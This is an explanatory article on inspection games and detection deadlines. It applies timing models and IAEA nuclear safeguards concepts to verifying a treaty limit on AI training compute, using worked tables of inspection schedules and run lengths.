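# Inspection games for timely detection of treaty violations

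## Why the time to detection matters, and how a game describes it

An inspection game is a mathematical model of a conflict between an inspector, who verifies compliance with a law, contract or treaty, and an operator, who has to comply but may gain by not doing so. The operator may be a company, a facility or a whole state. The inspector has the resources for only partial checks, and the operator can take those checks into account when choosing the moment of a violation. The problem therefore belongs to game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what someone else decides. One family of inspection games deals with how soon after a violation starts the inspector finds it.

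Certain detection is of little help if it comes too late. Even if inspectors measure all the material at a nuclear facility every 1 January and never miss a theft or diversion, an operator that removes plutonium on 2 January has almost twelve months before anyone notices. The *Safeguards Glossary* of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 2022) gives 7 to 10 days as the time needed to turn plutonium metal into weapon components.

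The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually cited as INFCIRC/153, is the model text for the agreements under which the agency inspects states. Its stated objective is the "timely detection" of diversion and the deterrence of diversion "by the risk of early detection". It also requires the agency to keep the number and intensity of routine inspections to the minimum needed for effective safeguards, and it allows at most one routine inspection a year at facilities with only small amounts of nuclear material. The inspector therefore cannot visit every day and has to decide when to make a few inspections.

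### The year, the inspections and the errors

Most timing models share a set-up described in *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020), a monograph that organizes several decades of such models. The inspection plan covers a reference period of length t0, usually a calendar year. The inspector carries out a full verification at the beginning and end of the period, such as the yearly count and measurement of a plant's inventory. The models assume that a full verification finds any violation, though Avenhaus and Krieger concede that in practice it can miss something. Between the two verifications, the inspector makes k lighter interim inspections. With k = 1, this might be a single visit at the end of June to count items and examine seals. The operator usually knows k, because an agreement fixes it, but does not know the dates of the interim inspections.

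The detection delay is the time between the start of a violation and its detection. If a diversion begins on 1 March and an inspection at the end of June detects it, the delay is four months.

Interim inspections can also make two kinds of error. The miss probability, β, is the chance that an inspection fails to find a violation that has already begun. If β = 0.2 and a violation starts on 1 January, an inspection at the end of June gives an expected detection delay of 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 12 = 7.2 months instead of six, because a violation that the inspection misses continues until the full verification. The false alarm probability, α, is the chance that an inspection accuses an operator that has complied so far. With α = 0.05 and four inspections a year, an honest operator can expect one false accusation every five years. An inspector cannot simply lower both probabilities, because demanding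 stronger evidence before raising an alarm lowers α but raises β.

### One interim inspection, worked through

Avenhaus and Krieger solve a small game in which an inspector with a single interim inspection can do slightly better than the common-sense choice of inspecting in the middle of the year. In calendar terms, the inspection can take place at the end of March, June or September. The operator can start its violation on 1 January or right after any of these inspection times. Neither player sees the other's choice, and the inspection is error-free. The table gives the detection delay in months for each combination.

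| Start of violation | Visit at end of March | Visit at end of June | Visit at end of September |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Right after end of March | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Right after end of June | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Right after end of September | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The operator wants a long time to detection and the inspector wants a short one. Game theorists call this a zero-sum game, because every month one player gains is lost by the other. If the inspector always comes at the end of March, an operator that knows this can start right after the visit and have nine months before detection. A fixed visit at the end of June limits that time to six months. But no pair of fixed choices is stable, because at least one player always has a reason to change dates.

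The solution is a mixed strategy, which chooses among actions at random with set probabilities. The inspector can carry out the best one in this game by rolling a die and visiting in March on a one or two, in June on a three, four or five, and in September on a six. Against this plan, a violation that starts on 1 January has an expected delay of 3 × 1/3 + 6 × 1/2 + 9 × 1/6 = 5.5 months. Starting right after the end of March or June also gives 5.5 months, and starting after September gives only three. The operator can secure an average of 5.5 months, whatever the inspector does, by starting on 1 January with probability 1/3, after March with probability 1/6 and after June with probability 1/2.

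This figure of 5.5 months is the minimax value of the game, the best result that a player can guarantee whatever the opponent does. Rothenstein and Zamir (2002) point out in *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time* that in a two-person zero-sum game, strategies with this guarantee also form a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing its strategy alone.

Randomizing brings only a modest improvement here. A fixed visit in June already cuts the worst delay from twelve months to six, and choosing the date with the die cuts it by another two weeks. That gain disappears if the inspector gives the three dates equal chances, because an operator that starts on 1 January then gets six months again. The result also depends on the table's assumption that a visit misses a violation that starts at the same moment. If the visit catches it instead, Avenhaus and Krieger obtain a value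 equivalent to four months.

Officials sometimes object to the more basic assumption that the operator will certainly violate. Avenhaus and Krieger answer with a comparison, taken from the safeguards literature, to airport security, which treats every bag as if it might contain something forbidden, without suspecting any particular passenger. The assumption also makes the best schedule depend only on technical quantities such as k and β, so nobody has to estimate how much a state would value a bomb or fear a sanction. However, the zero-sum game cannot be used to determine whether inspections would deter the operator from violating, because that requires those estimates.

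### Early detection or detection in time

The safeguards wording supports two different objectives, and Avenhaus and Krieger derive one class of models from each. "Early detection" suggests that the inspector should minimize the expected delay, which is known in the literature as "playing for time". "Timely detection" suggests a deadline. In these models, the inspector wins only if it detects the violation within a critical time, after which the violator has what it wanted. The inspector's performance is measured by the probability of timely detection, so a detection one day late is worth no more than one six months late.

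The two objectives can require different schedules, as the table above shows. If the critical time is three months, and detection after exactly three months counts as timely, an operator that starts right after the end of June avoids timely detection unless the visit comes in September. With the die, the chance of a September visit is only 1/6. Giving the three dates equal chances would raise the probability of timely detection to at least 1/3 for every possible start. But equal chances were worse for expected delay, at six months compared with 5.5. An inspector therefore has to know its objective before drawing up a calendar.

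Whether expected delay or a critical time fits better depends on how the harm arises. Rothenstein and Zamir have in mind a plant that discharges waste into a river. Each further week adds to the damage, so expected delay is a natural measure. A critical time fits better when the violator needs to reach a definite point. For diverted nuclear material, that point is a finished weapon component. For smugglers crossing a strait, another case that Avenhaus and Krieger treat, it is the end of the night. For a treaty that prohibits certain AI training runs, it would be the completion of the run.

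The role of timeliness in nuclear safeguards was never entirely settled. *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards* (Jennekens and Lovett, 1989) reported a broad range of views on how to define timeliness and how much of it the agency needed. The current IAEA glossary lists deterrence through the risk of early detection as an objective, but calls the level of deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable". It also ties inspection planning to "detection time", the time available for detecting a step towards a weapon. Game theorists often use the same phrase for the detection delay, so the two meanings are easy to confuse.

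### Other choices that define a model

A modeller also has to decide how to treat time. In discrete time, inspections and violations can begin only at set dates, as in the table, which suits an agency that has to respect working days. In continuous time they can begin at any moment. This makes the mathematics easier, but the solution may include a visit at 2:17 a.m. on a Sunday, an example from Avenhaus and Krieger, when nobody is there to let the inspector in. For a single interim inspection, the choice matters less as the number of possible dates grows. In *On the Asymptotic Behavior of a Discrete Time Inspection Game*, Krieger (2008) calculated a guaranteed expected delay of about 46 percent of the reference period with three possible dates (the 5.5 months above) and 37 percent with a hundred, close to the continuous result.

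What the operator can observe matters more. The operator cannot observe a hidden inspection, such as a check by remote surveillance. After a visible inspection, such as a site visit, it knows that one fewer inspection remains and can decide whether to start a violation now or wait. Safeguards visits are mostly visible. The IAEA's 1972 text even requires advance notice of routine inspections, at least 24 hours for the more sensitive facilities and a week for the others, although it lets the agency make some of them unannounced. Hidden inspections can also become visible by accident. In Rothenstein and Zamir's model, which has one hidden inspection, a false alarm reveals to the operator that the inspector has used it, and the operator's best reply is to violate at once.

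The operator and the inspector can each fix a whole plan at the start of the reference period or decide step by step as it goes on, which gives four variants of the game. The operator's choice has large effects, and Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, stresses how sensitively the best inspection strategy depends on what the operator learns during the game. The inspector's choice seems to matter much less. In the discrete-time games with known solutions, Avenhaus and Krieger find that the optimal expected delay is the same whether the inspector plans ahead or adapts, as long as the operator's way of planning stays the same.

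The last choice is whether the model includes no errors, only misses, or both misses and false alarms. Models typically include only misses when inspectors count a random sample of items, since the sample may not include the falsified one. Quantitative measurements can also produce false alarms, because an honest operator's figures can look wrong by chance. False alarms complicate the game considerably because both players lose from them, so the game is no longer zero-sum.

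Avenhaus and Krieger count 36 possible models by combining three settings (expected delay in discrete time, expected delay in continuous time, and a critical time in discrete time) with the four ways of planning and the three treatments of error. They do not count hidden and visible inspections separately, because these enter through the operator's ability to adapt. Researchers have not analysed all 36, and for some they have solutions only for one or two interim inspections.

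### A short history

The mathematics of inspection timing grew out of work on both equipment failure and arms control. In 1961 Derman studied equipment whose failure only an inspection can reveal. According to the summary in Roeloffs (1963), *Minimax surveillance schedules with partial information*, he found the schedule that minimizes the largest possible expected cost when nothing is known about when failures occur. A year later Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, written at the RAND Corporation, analysed a fixed number of inspections within a fixed period, with a nuclear test ban as one application. Avenhaus and Krieger consider it probably the first genuine inspection game in the open literature. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 then turned attention to nuclear material accounting and its measurement errors. Diamond (1982), in *Minimax Policies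 for Unobservable Inspections*, replaced Derman's failing machine with a strategic opponent and solved the game for any number of hidden inspections. Work on the timing of safeguards inspections has grown since about 1990, and more so after the International Atomic Energy Agency's Additional Protocol of 1997 made interim inspections more important. Other treaties have adopted interim inspections from nuclear safeguards, but analysts have so far applied timing games to them much less.

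## Setting the deadline for nuclear material

An inspector who plans against a critical time must first decide how long that time is. The IAEA estimates how much material a state needs for one nuclear explosive and how long the state would take to turn that material into weapon parts. It uses these estimates to decide how often to inspect.

### How much material, and how long it takes

The 2022 edition of the IAEA glossary defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". This is 8 kg for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium, in which at least 20 percent of the uranium is the isotope uranium-235, it is 25 kg of uranium-235. Both are direct-use materials, meaning that a state can make a weapon from them without further enrichment or irradiation in a reactor. Low-enriched uranium, which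 fuels most power reactors, is an indirect-use material, and its significant quantity is 75 kg of uranium-235. These figures allow for processing losses, so they are not critical masses, the smallest amounts that can sustain a chain reaction.

Conversion time is the time a state needs to turn nuclear material into the metal components of a weapon. It depends on the material's starting form. Plutonium metal needs only shaping, while plutonium in used reactor fuel must first be separated from highly radioactive waste, and low-enriched uranium must be enriched further. The 2022 glossary gives the same estimates of conversion time as the 2001 edition.

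| Starting material | Conversion time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days |
| Unirradiated compounds and mixtures of these, including scrap | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched, natural or depleted uranium; thorium | 3–12 months |

In the second row, pure compounds such as plutonium oxide are nearer to one week, and mixtures and scrap nearer to three.

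For these estimates, the IAEA assumes that all the necessary conversion and manufacturing plants exist, that the state has tested its processes (for example by making dummy components from a substitute material), and that it has already built, assembled and tested the non-nuclear parts of the weapon. The estimates also exclude the time needed to transport the diverted material to the conversion plant and to assemble the weapon. Most states would need longer than the estimated conversion times, but a short estimate is the cautious choice when an inspector cannot see how far a state has prepared.

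The shortest figure has some historical support. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, reconstructed the last weeks of work on the uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima. The Oak Ridge plant had probably not produced enough enriched uranium before 14 July 1945. The metal took about two days to reach Los Alamos, and the last finished components left New Mexico by air on 26 July. Cochran concludes that Los Alamos made them in nine days or less. As in the IAEA's assumptions, the non-nuclear parts were ready before the uranium.

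### From conversion time to an inspection calendar

The IAEA's 1972 model agreement does not quantify "timely detection" or "significant quantities". According to Cochran, the agency asked a standing advisory group of technical experts to do so, and the group submitted its estimates in 1977 after several years of work. The group described them as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, and the agency accepted them on that basis, without ever making them legal requirements.

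The 2001 edition of the IAEA glossary shows how the agency got from conversion time to a calendar. It defines detection time as the maximum time that may pass between a diversion and its detection, and states that this should correspond approximately to the conversion time. From this the agency derived its timeliness goals, which are target detection times for each category of material:

- one month for unirradiated direct-use material, which covers the first two rows of the table
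- three months for irradiated direct-use material
- one year for indirect-use material.

In the timing models, a timeliness goal is a critical time, and it determines the number of interim inspections, k. If the inspector comes at known, evenly spaced dates and never misses a diversion, a goal of one month requires 11 interim inspections between one yearly full verification and the next, a goal of three months requires three, and a goal of one year requires none.

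The agency put the goals into practice through its Safeguards Criteria, developed between 1988 and 1995. For each type of facility, the Criteria specify what inspectors must do and how often. They are based on the premise that any state may have the plants it needs to convert diverted material, whatever else is known about it.

### Abrupt and protracted diversion

The IAEA distinguishes abrupt diversion, in which a state takes a significant quantity all at once, from protracted diversion, in which it takes small amounts that add up to a significant quantity over a material balance period (the interval between two full inventories). The timeliness goals address only abrupt diversion.

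Abrupt and protracted diversion pose different problems for the inspector. After an abrupt diversion, the state has all the material it needs and can begin conversion the same day, so only an interim inspection can find the loss in time. The loss is also large, so a fairly simple check may be enough to reveal it.

A state that takes 8 kg of plutonium in equal monthly portions over a year removes about 0.67 kg a month and does not have the full amount until the twelfth month, when the yearly inventory is due anyway. An inspector who came after three months would be looking for a 2 kg shortfall, which measurement error could hide in a plant that processes plutonium as powder or liquid. The IAEA therefore relies mainly on the full yearly inventory to detect protracted diversion. It compares the amount of material that should be there with the amount the operator and inspectors measure, and tests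 whether measurement error can explain the difference.

This division of labour works less well at large plants. Cochran considers a pilot plant that separates plutonium from 80 tonnes of used fuel a year. About 1 percent of the fuel is plutonium, so the plant handles some 800 kg a year. If the books and the measurements typically differ by 0.5 to 1 percent, the unexplained difference is 4 to 8 kg a year, or up to one significant quantity. Some commercial plants are ten times larger. Cochran concludes that a state with such a plant could divert a significant quantity in about a month without detection. The timing models assume that a full verification finds any violation, and that assumption is hardest to defend at these large plants.

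The distinction between the two kinds of diversion also changed slightly in the 2022 glossary, where a single removal of less than a significant quantity may count as abrupt if it is a large fraction of the declared inventory.

### What the 2022 edition kept and dropped

The 2022 edition of the IAEA glossary keeps most of the older structure. It has the same significant quantities and conversion times, and it still describes conversion time as the basis for timely detection under the Safeguards Criteria. A facility's inspection goal still has a timeliness component, which concerns the abrupt diversion of one significant quantity during a calendar year. But the section on safeguards concepts no longer has an entry for the timeliness goals, so it no longer gives the deadlines of one month, three months and one year. The entry on inspection frequency still refers to "timeliness detection goals".

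The IAEA still uses timeliness goals. Its report *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) cites a July 2025 letter in which the agency reminded Iran that the goal for highly enriched uranium is one month. The report also calls these goals "performance targets", a term from a newer way of planning inspections.

The same change explains the glossary's new definition of detection time. In 2001 this was the longest delay the agency should allow between a diversion and its detection. In 2022 it is an estimate of the time available to detect a step in an acquisition path, which is a sequence of steps by which a state could obtain one significant quantity of weapon-usable metal. In a report to its governing board, the IAEA (2014) gave the example of a state with a uranium conversion plant and a research reactor. The state could divert uranium from the plant, make it into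 targets at a secret site, irradiate the targets in the reactor and then separate the plutonium they contain. The time left after detection is the duration of the remaining steps, so an inspector who detects only the last step has very little.

Under this approach the agency analyses the technically plausible paths for each state, without judging whether the state intends to follow any of them. It then sets a performance target for each step it wants to detect. The 2022 glossary's example of a target is a required probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a given period. Game theorists call this the timely detection probability, so the newer planning method is closer to the timing models than the old list of fixed intervals was.

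In the 2014 report, the IAEA explained that the Safeguards Criteria listed activities without the objectives behind them, and that inspectors had come to focus on completing the list. The agency began writing plans for individual states in the early 2000s. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, 53 such plans existed in 2014, and the agency had updated all of them by 2016. The Criteria remain the main basis for inspections in states without their own plans.

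Flexibility makes the system less open, because the plans are internal documents and outsiders can no longer look up the deadline for a given stock of plutonium. States also have to believe that the agency treats them fairly. *Performance Targets for Safeguards Effectiveness at the State Level* raises the problem of allocating inspection resources in ways that states accept as objective and non-discriminatory. A single deadline for each type of material was crude, but every state could see that it applied to the others too.

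### Monthly inspections against a process that takes weeks

By the IAEA's figures, monthly inspections are too infrequent to guarantee timely detection of a diversion of unirradiated direct-use material. Suppose inspectors come every 30 days on dates the state knows. A state that removes plutonium oxide right after a visit needs between 7 and 21 days to turn it into weapon components, and the next visit is 30 days away. If it removes plutonium metal, it finishes the components by the tenth day, almost three weeks before the next visit. Even if the state diverted the material at a random time, error-free inspections would detect the diversion within 7 days only 23 percent of the time, and within 21 days 70 percent of the time.

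The other two goals fit the conversion times somewhat better. The three-month goal for irradiated fuel equals the longest conversion time for that material but is three times the shortest. The one-year goal for low-enriched uranium also equals the longest conversion time but is four times the shortest.

Cochran accepts the estimated conversion time of 7 to 10 days for metal and finds it "puzzling" that the goal is a month. He thinks three weeks is too long for compounds, since a small shielded laboratory could reduce a few significant quantities of plutonium to metal in days. He recommends setting each goal at the lower end of the conversion time. He also reports that limited resources and resistance from member states kept inspections less frequent than the goals required.

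With fixed dates, a seven-day goal would require 52 interim inspections a year instead of 11. At some sites the agreements would not permit this. The 2022 IAEA glossary gives a ceiling of 50 person-days of routine inspection a year for a reactor or a sealed store, and even a short visit by one inspector counts as a full person-day. At plants that process plutonium or highly enriched uranium, the ceiling is much higher, at least 450 person-days. Where the amounts are large, the agreed effort may allow inspectors to be present continuously, even under a one-month goal. The gap between visits is most serious for material in storage, where inspectors depend on seals and cameras until they return.

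Cochran also argued that the significant quantities for direct-use materials are too large. He and his colleagues at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, estimated that a state with low technical capability could make a one-kiloton weapon with 3 kg of plutonium, and that a highly capable state would need only 1 kg. They proposed cutting the quantities by a factor of about eight. This would also affect the deadlines, because at 0.67 kg a month, the protracted diversion described above would pass 1 kg in the second month, long before the yearly inventory.

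Cochran's third criticism is harder to answer with more inspections. He argues that even a month is too short for the agency's staff to report to its board, for the board to report to the UN Security Council, and for diplomatic pressure to work. Detection does not stop a weapon unless somebody acts on it, but the IAEA does not subtract time for these steps from its conversion times. If a treaty designer did, the critical time for plutonium metal would probably be zero, and no schedule of inspections could meet it.

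As his main remedy, Cochran argues that states without nuclear weapons should not possess a significant quantity of unirradiated direct-use material or operate enrichment plants. Nor should they reprocess used fuel to separate its plutonium, even on a small scale. This rule would keep their material in the lower rows of the table, where conversion takes months. It would also be difficult to reconcile with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognizes every party's right to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. But the logic is sound, because when an inspector cannot shorten the detection delay enough, the alternative is to make a violation take longer.

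### Why the IAEA accepts longer deadlines in some states

The IAEA has allowed more time for detection in some states. Its 2001 glossary permits longer timeliness goals only when both the state has an additional protocol in force, which gives inspectors wider access to sites and information, and the agency has concluded that the state has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

The short estimates of conversion time assume that the state already has secret plants for making weapon components. If inspectors have good grounds to think that no such plants exist, they can add the time needed to build them. Cochran cites an Oak Ridge National Laboratory study, which estimated that a "quick and dirty" reprocessing plant would take four to six months to build and would produce its first 10 kg of plutonium about a week after starting up. With construction included, conversion would take well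 over the one to three months in the table. The agency can then make fewer routine checks at some facilities and concentrate, as its agreements require, on the material closest to weapon use.

The weakness of a longer deadline is that a state can build the secret plant before it diverts the material. The months of construction then help only if somebody notices the construction. Cochran doubts that anyone would notice a small enrichment plant, because a few hundred centrifuges use little power and fit in an ordinary building. He calculates that starting with fresh reactor fuel instead of natural uranium could reduce the number of simple centrifuges needed to make one significant quantity a year from about 2,700 to 450. A longer deadline at declared facilities therefore depends on finding undeclared ones, and better-timed visits to the declared sites cannot make up for a failure to find them.

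At a large declared enrichment plant, the conversion time for low-enriched uranium, 3 to 12 months, can be far too long a deadline for detection. *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (Goldston, Walker and Glaser, 2016) models a commercial plant that could fuel about 30 large reactors. In the model, the operator re-pipes one eighth of the plant to make weapons-grade uranium and keeps the rest running normally. Once the re-piping is finished, the plant could make 17 significant quantities in a month, starting with ten days' stored production.

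IAEA inspectors can enter the centrifuge halls of such plants at short notice, so the agency does not rely on yearly visits to detect enrichment above the declared level in time. Goldston and colleagues would add sensors that continuously measure the enrichment and flow of uranium in the pipes, so that alarms would prompt many of the visits that are now scheduled. The sensors would need extraordinarily low false alarm rates. An operator could also explain a stopped flow by reporting that part of the plant was closed for maintenance. The researchers therefore suggest remote seals on the ports an operator would use for re-piping, and detectors for hydrogen fluoride, a gas that forms when uranium hexafluoride escapes from an opened pipe.

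## Setting the deadline for a prohibited AI training run

The deadline for detecting a prohibited AI training run depends on how much computation the treaty prohibits and how fast the operator can do it, whereas the deadline for detecting a nuclear diversion depends mainly on what material the state has taken. Training repeatedly adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, in response to data. Developers train the largest models on thousands of specialized chips. The number of arithmetic operations used in training is a rough guide to how capable the model will be, so several treaty proposals prohibit training above a stated number of operations, known as a compute threshold.

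### From operations to days

Suppose a run needs C operations and the operator has N chips. Each chip has a peak speed of p operations per second, and the run achieves a share u of that peak, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. The run then takes

T = C / (N × p × u).

A cluster of 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second and running at 40 percent utilization, performs 8 × 10^18 operations per second. It reaches a threshold of 10^26 operations in 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days. With 100,000 chips, it takes about 29 days.

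The chip speed in this example is close to that of Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the H100's peak speed as 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. This draft treaty, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats 50 percent utilization as realistic but optimistic. It also accounts for training in 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise and about twice as fast. With both changes, the 145-day run takes about 58 days. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) makes the even more cautious assumption that a violator uses every chip at full speed.

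Each threshold fixes the product of the number of chips and the length of the run. For 10^26 operations at 40 percent utilization, that product is about 2.9 million H100-days, so the operator can finish quickly with many chips or slowly with few. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) use this total to test compliance by having a data center account for what its chips have done and show that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a violation. Because the operator chooses the number of chips, N, the inspector has to base the deadline on the largest number the operator could use without being noticed.

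### Thresholds and clusters in 2026

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements or their verification. Four specify a threshold for training runs, and these thresholds differ by up to a factor of a thousand. Scher and colleagues would prohibit runs above 10^24 operations, and Al Ramiah and colleagues runs above 10^25. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* and *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, both set the limit at 10^27. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest training runs have probably exceeded 10^26 operations, and that the computation they use has grown about fivefold a year.

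Clusters have grown quickly too. According to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI computing, the capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. It was equivalent to 760,000 H100s in May 2026, and Epoch projected that SpaceX's Colossus 2, in Tennessee, would reach 1.1 million in July. By November, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* listed Colossus 2 as the world's largest. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Chinese site equivalent to about 81,000 H100s.

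The table shows how long a single run using the whole cluster would take to reach each threshold, again assuming 10^15 operations per second and 40 percent utilization for each H100-equivalent. The figures for the two named sites are approximate because Epoch compares chips by their 8-bit speed.

| Cluster, in H100-equivalents | 10^24 | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 289 days | 8 years | 79 years |
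| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days | 8 years |
| 81,000 (Horinger) | 9 hours | 4 days | 36 days | 357 days |
| 1.1 million (Colossus 2) | 38 minutes | 6 hours | 3 days | 26 days |

An operator would rarely have a whole site free, since data centers also run finished models for customers. But 5 percent of Colossus 2 could perform 10^26 operations in 53 days.

A stricter threshold therefore keeps training further from the point where models may become dangerous, but leaves the inspector less time to detect a violation. At Horinger, an inspector has almost a year to find a run of 10^27 operations and nine hours to find one of 10^24.

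Two of the proposals avoid part of this problem by also capping the speed of a cluster. Aguirre's cap is 10^20 operations per second, so a single cluster would need 116 days to reach 10^27 operations even at full utilization. The cap in *A Narrow Path* is ten times lower, so the same run would take more than three years. Both caps are below the capacity of the largest sites of 2026, which would have to shrink or split up. Scher and colleagues would similarly limit clusters outside monitored facilities to 16 H100s, and calculate that a cluster of that size would need two years to reach 10^24 operations. A speed cap fails if the operator can spread one run over several clusters. Developers are still improving this technique, known as distributed training.

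Frontier runs, the largest of their time, last months because developers use bigger clusters to do more computation instead of finishing sooner. In Epoch AI's data on 38 large language models released since 2020, training time grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Epoch also estimates that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, since a competitor who starts later with better chips and algorithms would overtake them. *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”* tested an earlier version of the model behind this estimate. The lengths of past runs were consistent with most of the model's upper limits, but the data did not support its account of how developers decide how long to train.

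An inspector should not rely on the nine-month limit, because it depends on chips and algorithms continuing to improve. If a treaty froze both, a violator would no longer have that reason to hurry and might prefer to train for several years on a small cluster. The inspector would then have more time to detect the run, but there would be fewer signs of it.

### What remains for the inspector

The operator needs time T to complete the run, but the inspector has less time to detect it, because somebody must then analyse the evidence, confirm that it shows a violation and stop the run before it is complete. If these steps take R days, the critical time is T − R. The IAEA does not subtract R, but an AI treaty could hardly ignore it, because some of the runs in the table are shorter than any plausible investigation.

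No such treaty exists, so any value for the response time R is an assumption. Suppose analysts need three days to interpret the evidence, inspectors need five to confirm it on site, and the parties need two to shut down the chips. Subtracting these ten days leaves a critical time of 135 days for a 145-day run and 19 days for a 29-day run. A run of 10^26 operations on all of Colossus 2 would take less than ten days, so the inspector would have to find the evidence a week before the run began.

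The physical steps could be fast. The draft by Scher and colleagues suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any large cluster from an international airport within 12 hours, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from one point. Decisions may take much longer. In the draft, an executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, approves inspections of suspected violations, called challenge inspections. The council generally decides by consensus, so a member under suspicion might be able to delay the confirmation. If the operator refuses to stop, the remaining tools are diplomacy, sanctions and, in the end, force.

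The deadline also depends on when the violation starts. If a treaty prohibits only runs above C operations, an operator that has performed 90 percent of C has not yet violated it. Shavit proposes that chips save records of a model's weights during training, but a record from before the run crosses the threshold doesn't prove a violation, because the operator could have stopped there. Shavit's main calculation therefore guarantees detection only for runs of at least twice the threshold, and allows detection after the run has ended.

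A reporting threshold below the training limit solves most of this problem. Scher and colleagues require operators to report any run above 10^22 operations before it starts and to obtain the inspectors' written approval. An unreported run then becomes a provable violation at 1 percent of their 10^24 limit. Aguirre and *A Narrow Path* require a licence from 10^25 operations, which is also 1 percent of their limit. Such a rule lets the inspector use almost all of T.

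### Comparison with nuclear conversion time

The length of a run has the same role in this calculation as conversion time has in nuclear safeguards. Like the IAEA's estimates, the formula assumes that all preparations are complete. It takes the chips, data and code as ready and excludes the time needed to build a data center, which can be almost two years. Unlike conversion time, which depends on chemistry and metalworking, the length of a run can fall by a factor of ten if the operator rents more chips.

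Developers can also pause a training run and resume it later from any checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights. An operator that expects a visit could pause the run, give the chips permitted work, and resume after the inspectors leave. This makes the deadline harder to set, because the start date no longer shows how close the run is to finishing. The inspector has to estimate how many operations the run has accumulated so far, much as a nuclear inspector adds up small removals of material in a protracted diversion.

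The same feature shortens the deadline after an interruption. If inspectors stop a 145-day run when it is 90 percent complete and the operator keeps a checkpoint, the rest takes only about two weeks on the same chips. The operator can also move the checkpoint and continue elsewhere. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the weights of the largest openly available models at around one terabyte. A connection of 25 gigabits per second, the speed above which the draft treaty counts separate machines as one cluster, transmits that much in just over five minutes. A checkpoint with everything needed to resume training is several times larger, but moving it still takes only minutes or hours.

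A more serious difference is that a model stopped halfway through training can already be useful, while a half-finished weapon component has no military use. Shavit points out that a model's error falls at best logarithmically with computation, and concludes that missing a run of less than twice the threshold may do little harm. By the same reasoning, an operator stopped at half the threshold may have lost little. To catch a run before it is complete, Shavit suggests aiming to detect it at a fraction of the threshold. Aiming for half would reduce the 145 days to 72, and allowing ten days for a response would leave 62.

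Treaty designers can set the threshold well below the amount of computation at which they expect models to become dangerous. Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 operations because they do not expect models of that size to be dangerous with current algorithms, and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, had already used three times as much. If danger began at 10^26, an operator with 10,000 H100s would need 289 days to reach it, compared with three days to reach the threshold. Inspectors could then detect the run some weeks after it crossed the threshold and still be in time. But no one can reliably predict a model's capabilities from the amount of computation used to train it. The value of a partly trained model is therefore uncertain, so the deadline could be earlier or later than the date set by the threshold, and a cautious inspector would assume the earlier one.

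A missed deadline is much harder to repair when the model's weights can be copied. Inspectors who find diverted plutonium can weigh it and take it away. In training, developers routinely spread copies of the weights over many chips and save many checkpoints. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem, so even a state that had deleted every copy could not prove it. Use is also harder to control than training, since a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. Copying and the value of partial training together shorten the deadline. The inspector has to act before the first dangerous checkpoint exists, which may be long before the planned end of the run.

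Post-training is the one feature that appears to give the inspector more time. In this phase, which follows the main phase of pre-training, developers train the model further to follow instructions, reason or use tools. If the dangerous abilities appear only after post-training, its duration adds to T. Whether post-training counts towards the legal limit depends on the treaty. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports disagreement over whether thresholds should cover only pre-training or also later improvements.

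An operator can, however, skip pre-training by starting from an existing model. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 operations by mid-2025. Many of these are free to download, so Scher and colleagues set a separate limit of 10^23 operations for further training of models that predate the treaty. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would reach that limit in seven hours. Post-training thus lengthens the deadline for detecting a run from scratch, but it also creates a much shorter deadline for runs that start from an existing model.

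### Why the deadline shrinks

The IAEA's conversion times have stayed the same, but the equivalent for AI changes every year because developers find ways to reach the same capability with less computation. A tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency cuts the C needed for a given capability to a tenth, and shortens the 145-day run to about 15 days. If the treaty keeps its threshold, the prohibited run still takes 145 days, but operators can legally train a model that the threshold was meant to prevent. The parties then have to lower the threshold, which shortens the deadline.

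Estimates of the pace vary widely. Epoch AI uses a threefold gain per year, with a range of two to six, and Barnett cites estimates from three to 60. The next table applies the threefold figure to the 20,000-chip example, keeping the number and speed of the chips constant and subtracting ten days for the response. The last column gives the number of interim inspections needed per year, assuming that their dates are known and evenly spaced and that they never miss a violation.

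| Years after signature | Length of run | Critical time | Interim inspections needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 145 days | 135 days | 2 |
| 1 | 48 days | 38 days | 9 |
| 2 | 16 days | 6 days | 60 |
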